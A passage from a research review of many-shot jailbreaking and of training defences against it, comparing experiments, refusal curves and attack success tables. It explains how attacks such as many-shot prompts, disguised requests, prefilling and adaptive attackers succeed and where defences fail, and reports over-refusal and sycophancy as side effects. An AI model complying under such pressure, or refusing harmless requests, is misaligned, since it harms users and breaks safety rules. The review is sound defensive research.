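Both accounts describe pressure that works without the arguments McGuire's refutations were written to answer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of harmful content from the effect of seeing it as behaviour to continue. The researchers presented the same sets of eight answers, which gave dangerous advice about finance or extreme sports, either as an assistant's replies in a series of demonstrations or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 other questions, many unrelated to the advice, to see whether the bad behaviour had spread.

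Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often with the demonstrations than with the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. With the documents, it gave them less than 1% of the time. A question-and-answer layout had no effect when a label presented the exchanges as bad examples or as other people's cases. If the advice had worked by convincing the model, it should have had some effect in the documents too.

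Several other models showed no gap between the two conditions, so the effect is not universal. The experiment also used only eight examples, and it measured the spread of bad behaviour to other questions, not whether a model would answer a harmful request. It still shows that, for at least some models, text that is harmless when presented as information can cause harm when presented as a pattern to follow.

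A closer human parallel may be conforming to what others do. Someone who sees colleagues ignoring a rule may start ignoring it too, while still thinking it a good rule. The effect on a model is similarly tied to the situation, since its weights don't change and a new conversation starts without the examples. The parallel is imperfect because a many-shot prompt usually attributes the behaviour to the assistant itself, more like a false record of one's own past behaviour. Models seem to differ in how much this attribution matters. When Liu and colleagues asked models to continue a pattern, Gemini followed it whether the harmful text came from the assistant's earlier turns or from a software tool, whereas Grok 4.1 largely resisted when the text came from the tool.

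Inoculation against this kind of pressure would have to change how the model interprets the examples. If the model treats a hundred compliant replies as a record of how the assistant behaves, each one makes it more likely to comply. Making the model more reluctant at the start would not change this, but teaching it to treat the replies as signs of an attack could. Each additional example could then make refusal more likely, and longer prompts would no longer work better than shorter ones.

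## Does training on short many-shot attacks protect against longer ones?

Training on short many-shot attacks gives some protection against longer ones, but a long enough attack can probably still overcome it. Anil and colleagues trained models on attacks of up to ten shots. Harmful answers became less likely, but additional examples still weakened refusals as quickly as before. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a different model on attacks of up to 65 shots, after which extra examples had little or no effect. However, they tested only up to 48 shots, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to attacks longer than those in training. No published experiment appears to show refusals holding against attacks much longer than those the model was trained on.

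### More of the usual safety training

Anil and colleagues first checked whether extending ordinary safety training would protect against many-shot attacks. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on normal conversations. The intercept rose with training, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. But the slope did not fall, and enough examples could still produce harmful answers.

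Part of the rise in the intercept might have been an artefact of reinforcement learning, which can change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, has a similar effect. This could raise the NLL of a harmful answer without making the model any safer. The researchers therefore recalculated the curve at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. Even the best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the rise during training, so temperature doesn't explain most of the rise.

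Arora and colleagues saw a similar pattern in very small models. They trained these models on artificial sequences from five sources, then fine-tuned them on sequences from only one. A little fine-tuning greatly reduced the probability the models assigned to the other four sources, but left what they had learned about those sources largely intact, so examples in a prompt could bring the suppressed behavior back. Suppressing it even then took more fine-tuning, and larger models needed more than smaller ones. The largest model had only 114 million parameters, so the amounts don't carry over to chat models. But the experiment suggests why a small amount of fine-tuning might change the intercept and little else.

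### Ten shots in training, thirty in the test

For their targeted training, Anil and colleagues built prompts with one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which made eight kinds of prompt. In every case, they trained the model to give a harmless answer. Because half of the combinations ended with a harmless question, the model could not do well just by refusing whenever it saw a series of examples.

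The supervised version ran for up to about a billion tokens. The researchers then tested the model on prompts with 1 to 30 examples. The intercept had risen but the slope had barely changed, whether the examples showed harmful answers to harmful questions or harmful answers to harmless ones.

Adding more harmless example answers to the prompt, by contrast, no longer made a harmless answer more likely after enough training. This could mean either that the model already gave good answers without examples or that it had stopped learning from examples. But harmful examples still changed its behaviour, so it had not lost the ability to learn from examples in general.

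The reinforcement learning version started with a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Many-shot prompts of up to ten shots replaced the prompts that normally teach harmlessness. A preference model, which scores replies roughly as human raters would, penalised harmful answers. The intercept again rose while the slope stayed the same. Increasing the share of many-shot prompts in training, up to half, did not qualitatively change the result.

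Training on short attacks therefore helped against longer ones, making a harmful answer at 30 shots less likely than before. But an attacker could cancel the benefit by adding more examples, or by combining them with another kind of attack that lowers the intercept again.

Anil and colleagues also found no significant change in $K$, the floor of the curve. This result is less informative than the one about the slope, because a test of 30 shots can easily miss a floor. Suppose two models have these invented curves:

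$$\text{NLL}_A = 20\,n^{-0.4} \qquad\qquad \text{NLL}_B = 17.9\,n^{-0.5} + 2.1$$

| Shots | Model A (no floor) | Model B (floor of 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The curves for models A and B stay within 5% of each other up to 30 shots, and measurement noise could hide a gap that small. If a model becomes dangerous at a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 2, model A fails after about 316 shots and model B never does. A developer can only tell which kind of model they have by running much longer tests.

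### Training at nearly full length

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that encouraged the model either to answer harmful requests or to insult the user. The harmful-request attacks had 8 to 49 shots, and 49 was the most that fitted reliably within the researchers' limit of 8,192 tokens. The insult attacks had 8 to 65. Each attack ended with a suitable reply, and the researchers trained the model only on that reply, not the bad ones before it. The other examples were ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's general behaviour, and number-sequence puzzles, to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

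The researchers tested the model on 100 final questions from each of four collections, with up to 48 shots. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude judged appropriate. GPT-4 Turbo's figures were similar, and with 48 shots it judged 97% of the trained model's replies to the insult prompts appropriate.

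| Questions | Before training: 0 shots | Before: 4 shots | Before: longest | After training: 0 shots | After: 4 shots | After: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 95 | 96 | 56 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, new source | 99 | 94 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Harmful requests, another new source | 99 | 97 | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Insults | 98 | 58 | 4 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

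The longest prompts had 48 shots, except in the second new collection of harmful requests, where they had 28. Before training, the model nearly always gave insulting or otherwise inappropriate replies after 48 insulting examples. After training, the examples had almost no visible effect. The model also improved on questions from sources it had not trained on.

Ackerman and Panickssery measured how much the logarithm of the average NLL per token changed with each doubling of the shots. For insults, the slope was −0.013 before training and 0.001 after it, so additional examples no longer made insults more likely. On the new collections of harmful requests, the slopes after training were 0.010 and 0.002. A positive slope means that additional examples made the harmful answer less likely, as one would expect if the model had begun to treat a long run of compliance as a sign of an attack.

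On harmful requests from the source used in training, the slope was still −0.011. It's odd that the decline persisted on the most familiar questions and disappeared on the others. This decline means the trained model might eventually fail on these requests, even though it replied appropriately to 98% of them at 48 shots.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimated when that would happen. Harmful answers seemed to begin when the NLL per token fell to about 1, where its logarithm is zero. At 48 shots the logarithm was still 0.03, so at a slope of −0.011 it would reach zero after

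$$\frac{0.03}{0.011} \approx 2.7 \text{ doublings}$$

which is roughly 300 shots. The paper gives the figure as about $2^8$, or 256. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, since the two ends of the slope's confidence interval give about 240 and 480 shots. It also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

According to the paper, an attack of that size would need about 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so researchers could test the projected point of failure directly. Attack success in Kim's tests also rose sharply near the longest lengths, which is a reason not to rely on a straight-line projection.

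In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the bad replies inside the attacks. They hoped this would help it distinguish its own turns from those of an assistant described in a user's message. The slopes flattened markedly, and other abilities seemed unaffected, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

### Effects on harmless requests

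The trained model refused significantly fewer suspicious-looking but harmless requests than the original model did, and about as many harmful ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested 200 requests of each kind.

The model also kept its ability to learn from examples. On the task with strings of ones and zeros, it did essentially as well as before with up to 64 examples in the prompt. This is encouraging, but the training data included number puzzles to preserve this ability, so the result may not apply to tasks less like those puzzles, such as translation.

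General conversation suffered little. On MT-Bench, which scores replies over two turns, the average was 7.73 after training and 7.85 before, a difference well within chance. When the judges compared the two models' replies side by side, however, they noticed a change in style:

| Situation | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, set 1 | 48–52% | 29–36% |
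| Refusals, set 2 | 67–70% | 11–15% |
| Ordinary questions after unrelated exchanges | 20–23% | 52–59% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 18–22% | 53% |

The ranges cover the two judges, and the remaining comparisons had no clear winner. The original model tended to refuse with a stock apology, while the trained model explained what was wrong with the specific request. In ordinary conversation, the trained model gave shorter explanations and fewer lists, which the judges liked less. When the judges rated each reply separately, they found no significant difference in appropriateness. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would prevent the change in style.

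These tests don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests at the end of an attack. The suspicious-looking requests were tested on their own. The insult prompts did end with harmless questions, but the judges checked only whether a reply broke the usual safety rules, so a needless refusal could have passed.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

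| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Shots in training | 1–10 | 8–49 or 8–65 |
| Shots in the test | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Amount of supervised training | Up to about 1 billion tokens | About 4,000 examples |
| Slope after training | Almost unchanged | Flatter or gone |

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of formats in their data. Half of their attacks labelled the speakers with the model's standard role markers, and half used other labels. They write that a model trained without this variety does not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees only one format can learn to react to the format instead of the behaviour. But their published comparisons don't include a model trained on one format, so they don't show how much the variety contributed.

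Attack length is another likely reason the results differ. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only attacks no longer than those they had trained on, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times the length they had trained on. A model trained on 48-shot attacks can resist them without having learned anything that would help it against 480-shot attacks.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. The Claude models had trained on attacks with fewer than ten shots, which cover about two thirds of the range from 1 to 30 shots on a logarithmic scale. If training had removed the effect of examples at those lengths, the line should have been flat up to ten shots and fallen only after that. Anil and colleagues instead found almost the same slope as before, which suggests that the training did little to stop the build-up even at those lengths.

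The short training attacks may have been too weak. Claude 2.0 hardly ever gave harmful answers at eight shots, so a similar model would already have refused nearly all of them. Training on refusals it would have given anyway could make those refusals more probable without teaching the model to ignore a hundred bad examples. The longer attacks in the Llama experiment often succeeded before training, so the model had mistakes to correct. If this is the reason, training attacks have to be strong enough that the model might comply. McGuire thought something similar about people, although the mechanism would be different.

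The models also differed in their earlier training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the family, describes fine-tuning that already included safe replies after examples of unsafe behaviour. Ackerman and Panickssery's "untuned" model had therefore probably already been trained against many-shot attacks, and their training may have partly reinforced existing resistance. Size could matter too, if larger chat models need more training to suppress a behaviour, as was the case among Arora's small models.

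Two other differences are less promising explanations. Ackerman and Panickssery used at most about 33 million tokens of training data, far less than Anil and colleagues, so they did not succeed by training for longer. They also averaged the NLL over the tokens of each answer, whereas Anil and colleagues summed it. For answers of a fixed length, this difference moves the line on a log-log plot up or down without changing its slope.

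### A different attack where short training suffices

Short training can protect against long attacks of at least one other kind. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Its theoretical analysis concludes that resisting a suffix of length $M$ takes training only on suffixes with a length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$:

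$$L_{\text{train}} = \Theta(\sqrt{M})$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two quantities grow at the same rate, up to a constant factor. A developer would need training suffixes only twice as long to resist a suffix four times as long. The researchers also trained and tested five models with suffixes of different lengths.

This is the closest published result to the hope behind inoculation, but it probably doesn't apply to shots. If the same rule held for shots, with a constant of one, training at ten shots would protect a model up to a hundred. But in the experiment by Anil and colleagues, harmful answers kept becoming more likely as the number of shots rose to 30. There is also no obvious reason for shots and suffixes to follow the same rule, since a longer suffix gives an attacker more tokens to adjust in a single disturbance, whereas each additional shot is another example of the assistant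 complying.

The case for training on short attacks is also weaker for many-shot prompts than for adversarial suffixes. Finding a long suffix takes a difficult search that uses a lot of memory and computing time, so a developer saves much of both by using short ones. But a developer who already has a collection of examples can make a long many-shot prompt by joining them together. The longer prompts mainly add to the memory and computing time needed for training.

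### Larger models and reasoning models

Meta reported more success than Anil and colleagues did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the fine-tuning effectively neutralised longer attacks, even those with 256 shots, with little or no effect on false refusals overall. It does not give the lengths of the training attacks, so they could have been as long as the test attacks. Meta also did not measure false refusals on many-shot prompts, because it had no harmless ones to match its attacks.

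This success is hard to reconcile with how the smaller Llama model responded to insult prompts. Before Ackerman and Panickssery trained it, Claude found only 4% of its replies appropriate. Meta's published results focus on its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, and its tests are internal and may have covered different kinds of bad behaviour. A defence may work on the largest model in a family but not the smallest, or it may stop a model from answering dangerous questions but not from copying insults.

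Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned model was better at resisting prompts full of harmful examples but worse at resisting prompts full of harmless ones. Training against harmful examples may therefore leave a model vulnerable to failures caused by prompt length itself. A test that varies only the number of harmful shots would not distinguish these failures from those caused by the harmful content.

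Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may gain some resistance without training on these attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither of which had trained against the attacks in the study. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage full of examples with wrong answers. Longer passages misled the models more often, but at any length, the attack's success fell towards zero as the models did more reasoning.

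The results for harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% of the time on reworded versions, where more reasoning did not seem to help. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because people could disagree about whether many of the answers broke the rules. More reasoning can't resolve that kind of ambiguity, though it can help a model apply a clear rule under pressure.

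Reasoning and training may also work better together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when attacks resemble the model's training data and when the model is already fairly robust. If this is true of many-shot attacks, training on them would make later reasoning more effective. But the benefit might shrink as attacks grew longer and less like the ones in training.

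Developers' published safety results for newer models don't necessarily show whether training on short many-shot attacks protects against longer ones. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes safeguard tests, including new and more difficult ones, but an overall pass rate can't show whether resistance weakens as the number of examples grows. That requires results at several lengths, preferably reported with the lengths used in training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* is more recent than the training experiments and tests several lengths, but its defence adds text to the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.

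### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary only the length of the training attacks. Researchers could train separate copies of one open model on attacks of up to 8, 32 and 128 shots, using the same total number of tokens for each copy. They would then test every copy at one, two, four and eight times its maximum training length. Ackerman and Panickssery's projection implies about 125 tokens per shot, so the longest test, with 1,024 shots, would take up about 128,000 tokens, which Llama 3.1 can read.

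To test Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation, one copy of the model at each length should train on a single format and another on several. A control copy should train on refusing requests that come without examples and on long harmless prompts. If the control did just as well, the improvement would not be due to practice on many-shot attacks.

The researchers should fit the slope separately for familiar and unfamiliar lengths, because a single line through both could hide a change where the training ends. The possible results would mean different things:

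| Result beyond the training length | What the model probably learned |
|---|---|
| The line has the same slope as before training but starts higher | To be more reluctant at first, with no change in how examples build up |
| The line is flat up to the training maximum, then falls | To resist attacks of familiar length |
| The line falls, then levels off above the danger point | To limit the total effect of the examples |
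| The line stays flat or rises at every length tested | To discount the examples, or to treat them as a sign of an attack |

The experiment also needs to check, at every test length, that the models can learn an ordinary task such as translation from examples and that they answer harmless requests that follow a series of harmful exchanges. Prompts of the same length with no examples of compliance would show how much of any failure comes from length alone.

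If adding shots still didn't weaken refusals at eight times the training length, that would be much stronger evidence for inoculation than either existing experiment. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment on a larger model, because a model that learns faster from its prompt might need more training than one with 8 billion parameters.

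## Does training on some attacks protect against unfamiliar ones?

Training on some attacks usually protects a model against close variants, but only sometimes against attacks that work quite differently. In one experiment, training against one kind of pressure raised the success rate of another from 49% to 87%. Some of the apparent protection against unfamiliar attacks comes from models refusing more requests of every kind.

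Inoculating people against some objections to a belief also protected them against new objections to it, but researchers did not test whether this umbrella protection extended to a different kind of pressure. Researchers have tested this in models.

### The training loop

Adversarial training is a loop. A developer searches for attacks that succeed against the current model, pairs each with the answer the model should have given (usually a refusal), and trains the model on the pairs. The developer then tests the model on attacks left out of training and feeds any new failures into the next round. In mathematical terms, the aim is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst attack in a set $A$:

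$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \max_{a \in A} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, a(x),\, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a(x)$ is the same request with attack $a$ applied, and $y$ is the desired refusal. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model assigns the refusal a high probability. The formula covers only the attacks in $A$, so any protection against other attacks is a side effect.

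Researchers use "held-out" to describe many different tests. In the easier ones, the attack uses a familiar disguise for a new harmful request, or rewords or modifies a familiar strategy. A harder test uses a strategy absent from training, such as many-shot pressure on a model trained only on role-play attacks. The test is harder still if the attacker can study the defended model's replies and try again. McGuire's new objections were closest to a modified strategy.

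### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for successful attacks after release and quickly adapt a filter to them, since nobody can foresee every attack. The filter is a separate model that checks each prompt before the chat model answers it.

The researchers gave the filter one example of each of six attack strategies. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful topics, and the researchers fine-tuned the filter on these and ordinary user prompts. Averaged over three chat models, attack success fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. About 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded without them, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full number.

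The modified many-shot attack contained more examples than the version used in training, so this was partly a test of longer attacks. But the filter had been trained on an example of each of the six strategies, including many-shot pressure. The results show that a defender can adapt quickly to a known threat, but not whether the filter would have stopped a strategy missing from its training.

The filter blocked few additional harmless prompts. However, those prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training data, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the result look better than it should. They also warn that attackers who knew how the filter adapted might find ways to exploit it.

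### How far a refusal reaches

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, treat unfamiliarity as a distance. Suppose that training a model to refuse a prompt $s$ also makes it refuse every attack within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. After training on a set of prompts $D$, the model is safe in the region

$$V_\varepsilon(D) = \bigcup_{s \in D} B(s, \varepsilon)$$

where $B(s, \varepsilon)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $s$. Attacks outside all the balls succeed.

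The researchers work out what follows in a deliberately simple case. Imagine five attacks evenly spaced around a circle whose circumference is 1. An attacker reveals one per round, and the developer can create extra training data by moving a known attack a third of the way around. The moved copy never lands exactly on another attack. Its closest miss is

$$\left| \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{5} \right| = \tfrac{1}{15}$$

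If $\varepsilon$, the distance each refusal reaches, is below 1/15, the copies give no protection, and each of the five attacks succeeds once before the developer can patch it. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger, the copies protect against attacks the developer has not seen, and the attacker succeeds only three times. With $p$ attacks and $q$ possible positions for the copies, the threshold is $\gcd(p,q)/(pq)$, where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

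To test whether refusals in real models extend only a limited distance from the training prompts, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 47 attack prompts. They then tested the models on 2,999 other prompts, sampling ten replies to each. For each test prompt, they measured the distance between the model's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training prompt.

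In all three models, refusal depended strongly on that distance, and the training generalised only to nearby attacks. The models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so they had not learned to refuse everything. The refusal rate fell gradually instead of dropping suddenly at a boundary, so a single radius $\varepsilon$ is a simplification.

Forty-seven prompts is a very small training set, and the researchers changed only a small number of weights. A larger set might make each learned refusal generalize to more unfamiliar attacks, or it might just add to the individual attacks the model refuses. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't vary the number or variety of training prompts. All the test prompts also came from one dataset, so refusals dropped even among attacks with a common source. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's view that a model needs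 varied formats in training, since varied examples cover more kinds of attack than similar ones.

### From hostile conversations to many-shot prompts

Two methods from 2025, MTSA (reinforcement learning) and MUSE (preference training), train models on conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares its own defence with both methods on many-shot prompts and hostile conversations. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of harmful requests, with 32 examples in the many-shot prompts.

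| Attack | No added training | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 63.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Strengthened many-shot | 68.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 77.0 | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| Adaptive hostile conversation | 60.0 | 27.0 | 24.5 |

Training on conversations appears to provide umbrella protection, meaning that it also protects against unfamiliar attacks. It more than halved the success of many-shot prompts. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with many-shot success falling from 39.5% to 16.5% under MTSA and 14.5% under MUSE.

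The reductions are nearly uniform. MTSA cut attack success to 44 to 45% of its original rate in every row, and MUSE cut it to 39 to 41%. If the models had learned to recognise hostile conversations in particular, success rates should have fallen more for the two conversational attacks than for the many-shot ones. A general increase in reluctance to answer would explain the pattern better, and the tests on harmless requests support that explanation. MUSE raised Llama's refusals from 9.0% to 28.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, and from 8.0% to 17.0% on a similar set.

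If refusals of many-shot attacks count as hits and refusals of XSTest requests count as false alarms, MUSE raised Llama's $d'$, the measure of discrimination used for fake-news games, only from about 1.0 to 1.3. Llama became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and much more likely to refuse both.

MTSA and MUSE also slightly reduced general ability. Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 42.0 to 36.5 with MTSA and to 38.0 with MUSE. Because the comparison always used 32 examples, it doesn't show whether either method reduced the effect of adding more examples or only made the model more resistant at the start.

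A many-shot prompt looks like a long conversation, so it was not completely unfamiliar to these models, even though the attacker writes both sides.

### Treating a disguised request like a plain one

Many attacks disguise a request that the model would refuse if it were stated plainly. Consistency training teaches the model to treat the disguised request as it treats the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

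The output version records the model's answer $y$ to the plain request $x$, then trains the model to give the same answer to the disguised request $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\right], \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model supplies its own refusals. The activation version ignores the answer and trains the model to process the two requests in the same way internally:

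$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \right\|^2\right]$$

The symbol $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the model's activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. The researchers applied this loss only to the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model unstable.

Both versions assume that the model already handles the plain request well. If it doesn't, consistency training can make it consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 training pairs per model. As a result, they trained only on attacks that had worked. The short many-shot attacks that Anil and colleagues trained on were probably too weak to pass this filter.

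The table gives percentages for two of the five models. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, so lower figures are better. The other two columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest: answered | WildJailbreak, harmless: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
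| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, output | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Output training stopped far more attacks than activation training, but usually had larger side effects. After output training, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Preference training on the same pairs protected Gemini about as well as output training, but Gemini then answered only 63.8% of those harmless prompts.

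After output training, Gemini's ability to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, measured by $d'$, rose from about 1.6 to 2.5 on ClearHarm but slipped from 2.1 to 2.0 on WildguardTest. These values are rough because the false-alarm rate comes from only 105 harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out training examples of suspicious but harmless requests and expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

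The test included both attacks seen in training and unfamiliar ones, and the published scores combine them. The large drops show that the training worked on the mixture, but not how much of the improvement came from the attacks seen in training.

Consistency training would, in principle, suit many-shot pressure well. It would train the model to answer a question the same way whether the question appears alone or after a hundred examples of compliance. If the model did this, adding examples would have no effect. The difficulty, as with any attempt to weaken learning from examples, is preserving the model's ability to learn from harmless ones.

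### An attacker who can adapt

Output training has the model imitate a fixed set of answers, and the model may learn the wording instead of the behaviour. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write its own answer to the disguised request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then assesses each token. For token $y_t$, the measure of disagreement is

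$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model starts to comply, the frozen copy assigns a low probability to the complying words, so $\delta_t$ is large and training pushes the model away from them. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model is currently making rather than a set collected earlier.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play, then tested them on other requests, first using a fixed list of attacks. Next, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever it got a harmful answer. Each attacking model had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it had not practised on. The table shows attack success and scores on ordinary tasks, all in percent.

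| Model and training | Fixed attacks | Adapting attacker | Science questions | Maths problems | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed answers | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, own answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed answers | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
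| Qwen3-8B, own answers | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, fixed answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, own answers | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

The two kinds of training looked equally good against fixed attacks. They performed very differently against the adapting attacker on Qwen3-4B, where training on fixed answers had seemed perfect. Most of the other experiments on transfer to unfamiliar attacks did not train an attacker against the finished defence, so they could also overstate how well the defence works.

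The perfect score for gpt-oss-20b after training on fixed answers means little, because the model answered only 3.5% of the four-option science questions correctly. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers to most prompts. Training on a model's own answers avoided this collapse, but Qwen3-8B still lost more than 20 points on maths, and all three models became worse at following instructions. These losses seem inconsistent with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

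Zero successes in 83 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, the attacking model learned from examples of the same role-play strategy that the defenders had trained on. It could adapt its wording well, but nothing led it to try many-shot pressure or any other approach. The experiment is good evidence of protection against a determined attacker using a familiar method.

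### From one kind of pressure to another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained copies of Gemma-3-27B against one problem each, then tested every copy on four problems:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's wrong answer
- disguised harmful requests
- replies that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work
- prefilling, in which an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's own reply

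The table shows the results, and lower is better for every measure. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, and distress is an average score out of 10. The prefilling figure is the increase in compliance caused by the supplied words.

| Training | Sycophancy | Disguised requests: attack success | Distress | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
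| Against disguised requests | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against distress | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The copy trained against disguised requests became less than half as sycophantic, even though its training included no sycophancy prompts. It also did much better under rejection and somewhat better under prefilling. The training therefore transferred to a different kind of pressure, which experiments on variants of familiar attacks can't show.

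Transfer can also do harm. The copy trained against distress learned to stay calm and keep helping a dissatisfied user, and it then complied with 87% of the disguised harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training carries over when both situations call for the same correction and can backfire when they call for opposite ones. For many-shot pressure, this suggests training on problems that are solved by ignoring misleading context, and checking the effect of any training that rewards persistence or agreeableness.

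Their explanation doesn't account for why training against disguised requests gave no protection against them on this model, although it helped with the other three problems. Irpan and colleagues had used output training on a Gemma 3 model of the same size and cut attack success on requests from the same source from 76.4% to 11.0%. The details of the training data or procedure evidently matter a great deal. Also, each row of Gautam's table comes from a single model.

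The prefilling column shows the model's compliance after prefilling minus its ordinary compliance, so a model could score better by becoming more willing to answer harmful requests in general. That may explain some of the apparent gain from training against distress.

Another of their experiments is closer to many-shot pressure. A series of individually harmless biographical facts in a prompt can lead a model to speak as a notorious person and adopt that person's views. The researchers trained Gemma on 200 prompts about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, and tested it on 44 characters with up to 32 facts each. Output training eliminated the impersonation for every character and number of facts, without harming the model's ordinary good behaviour.

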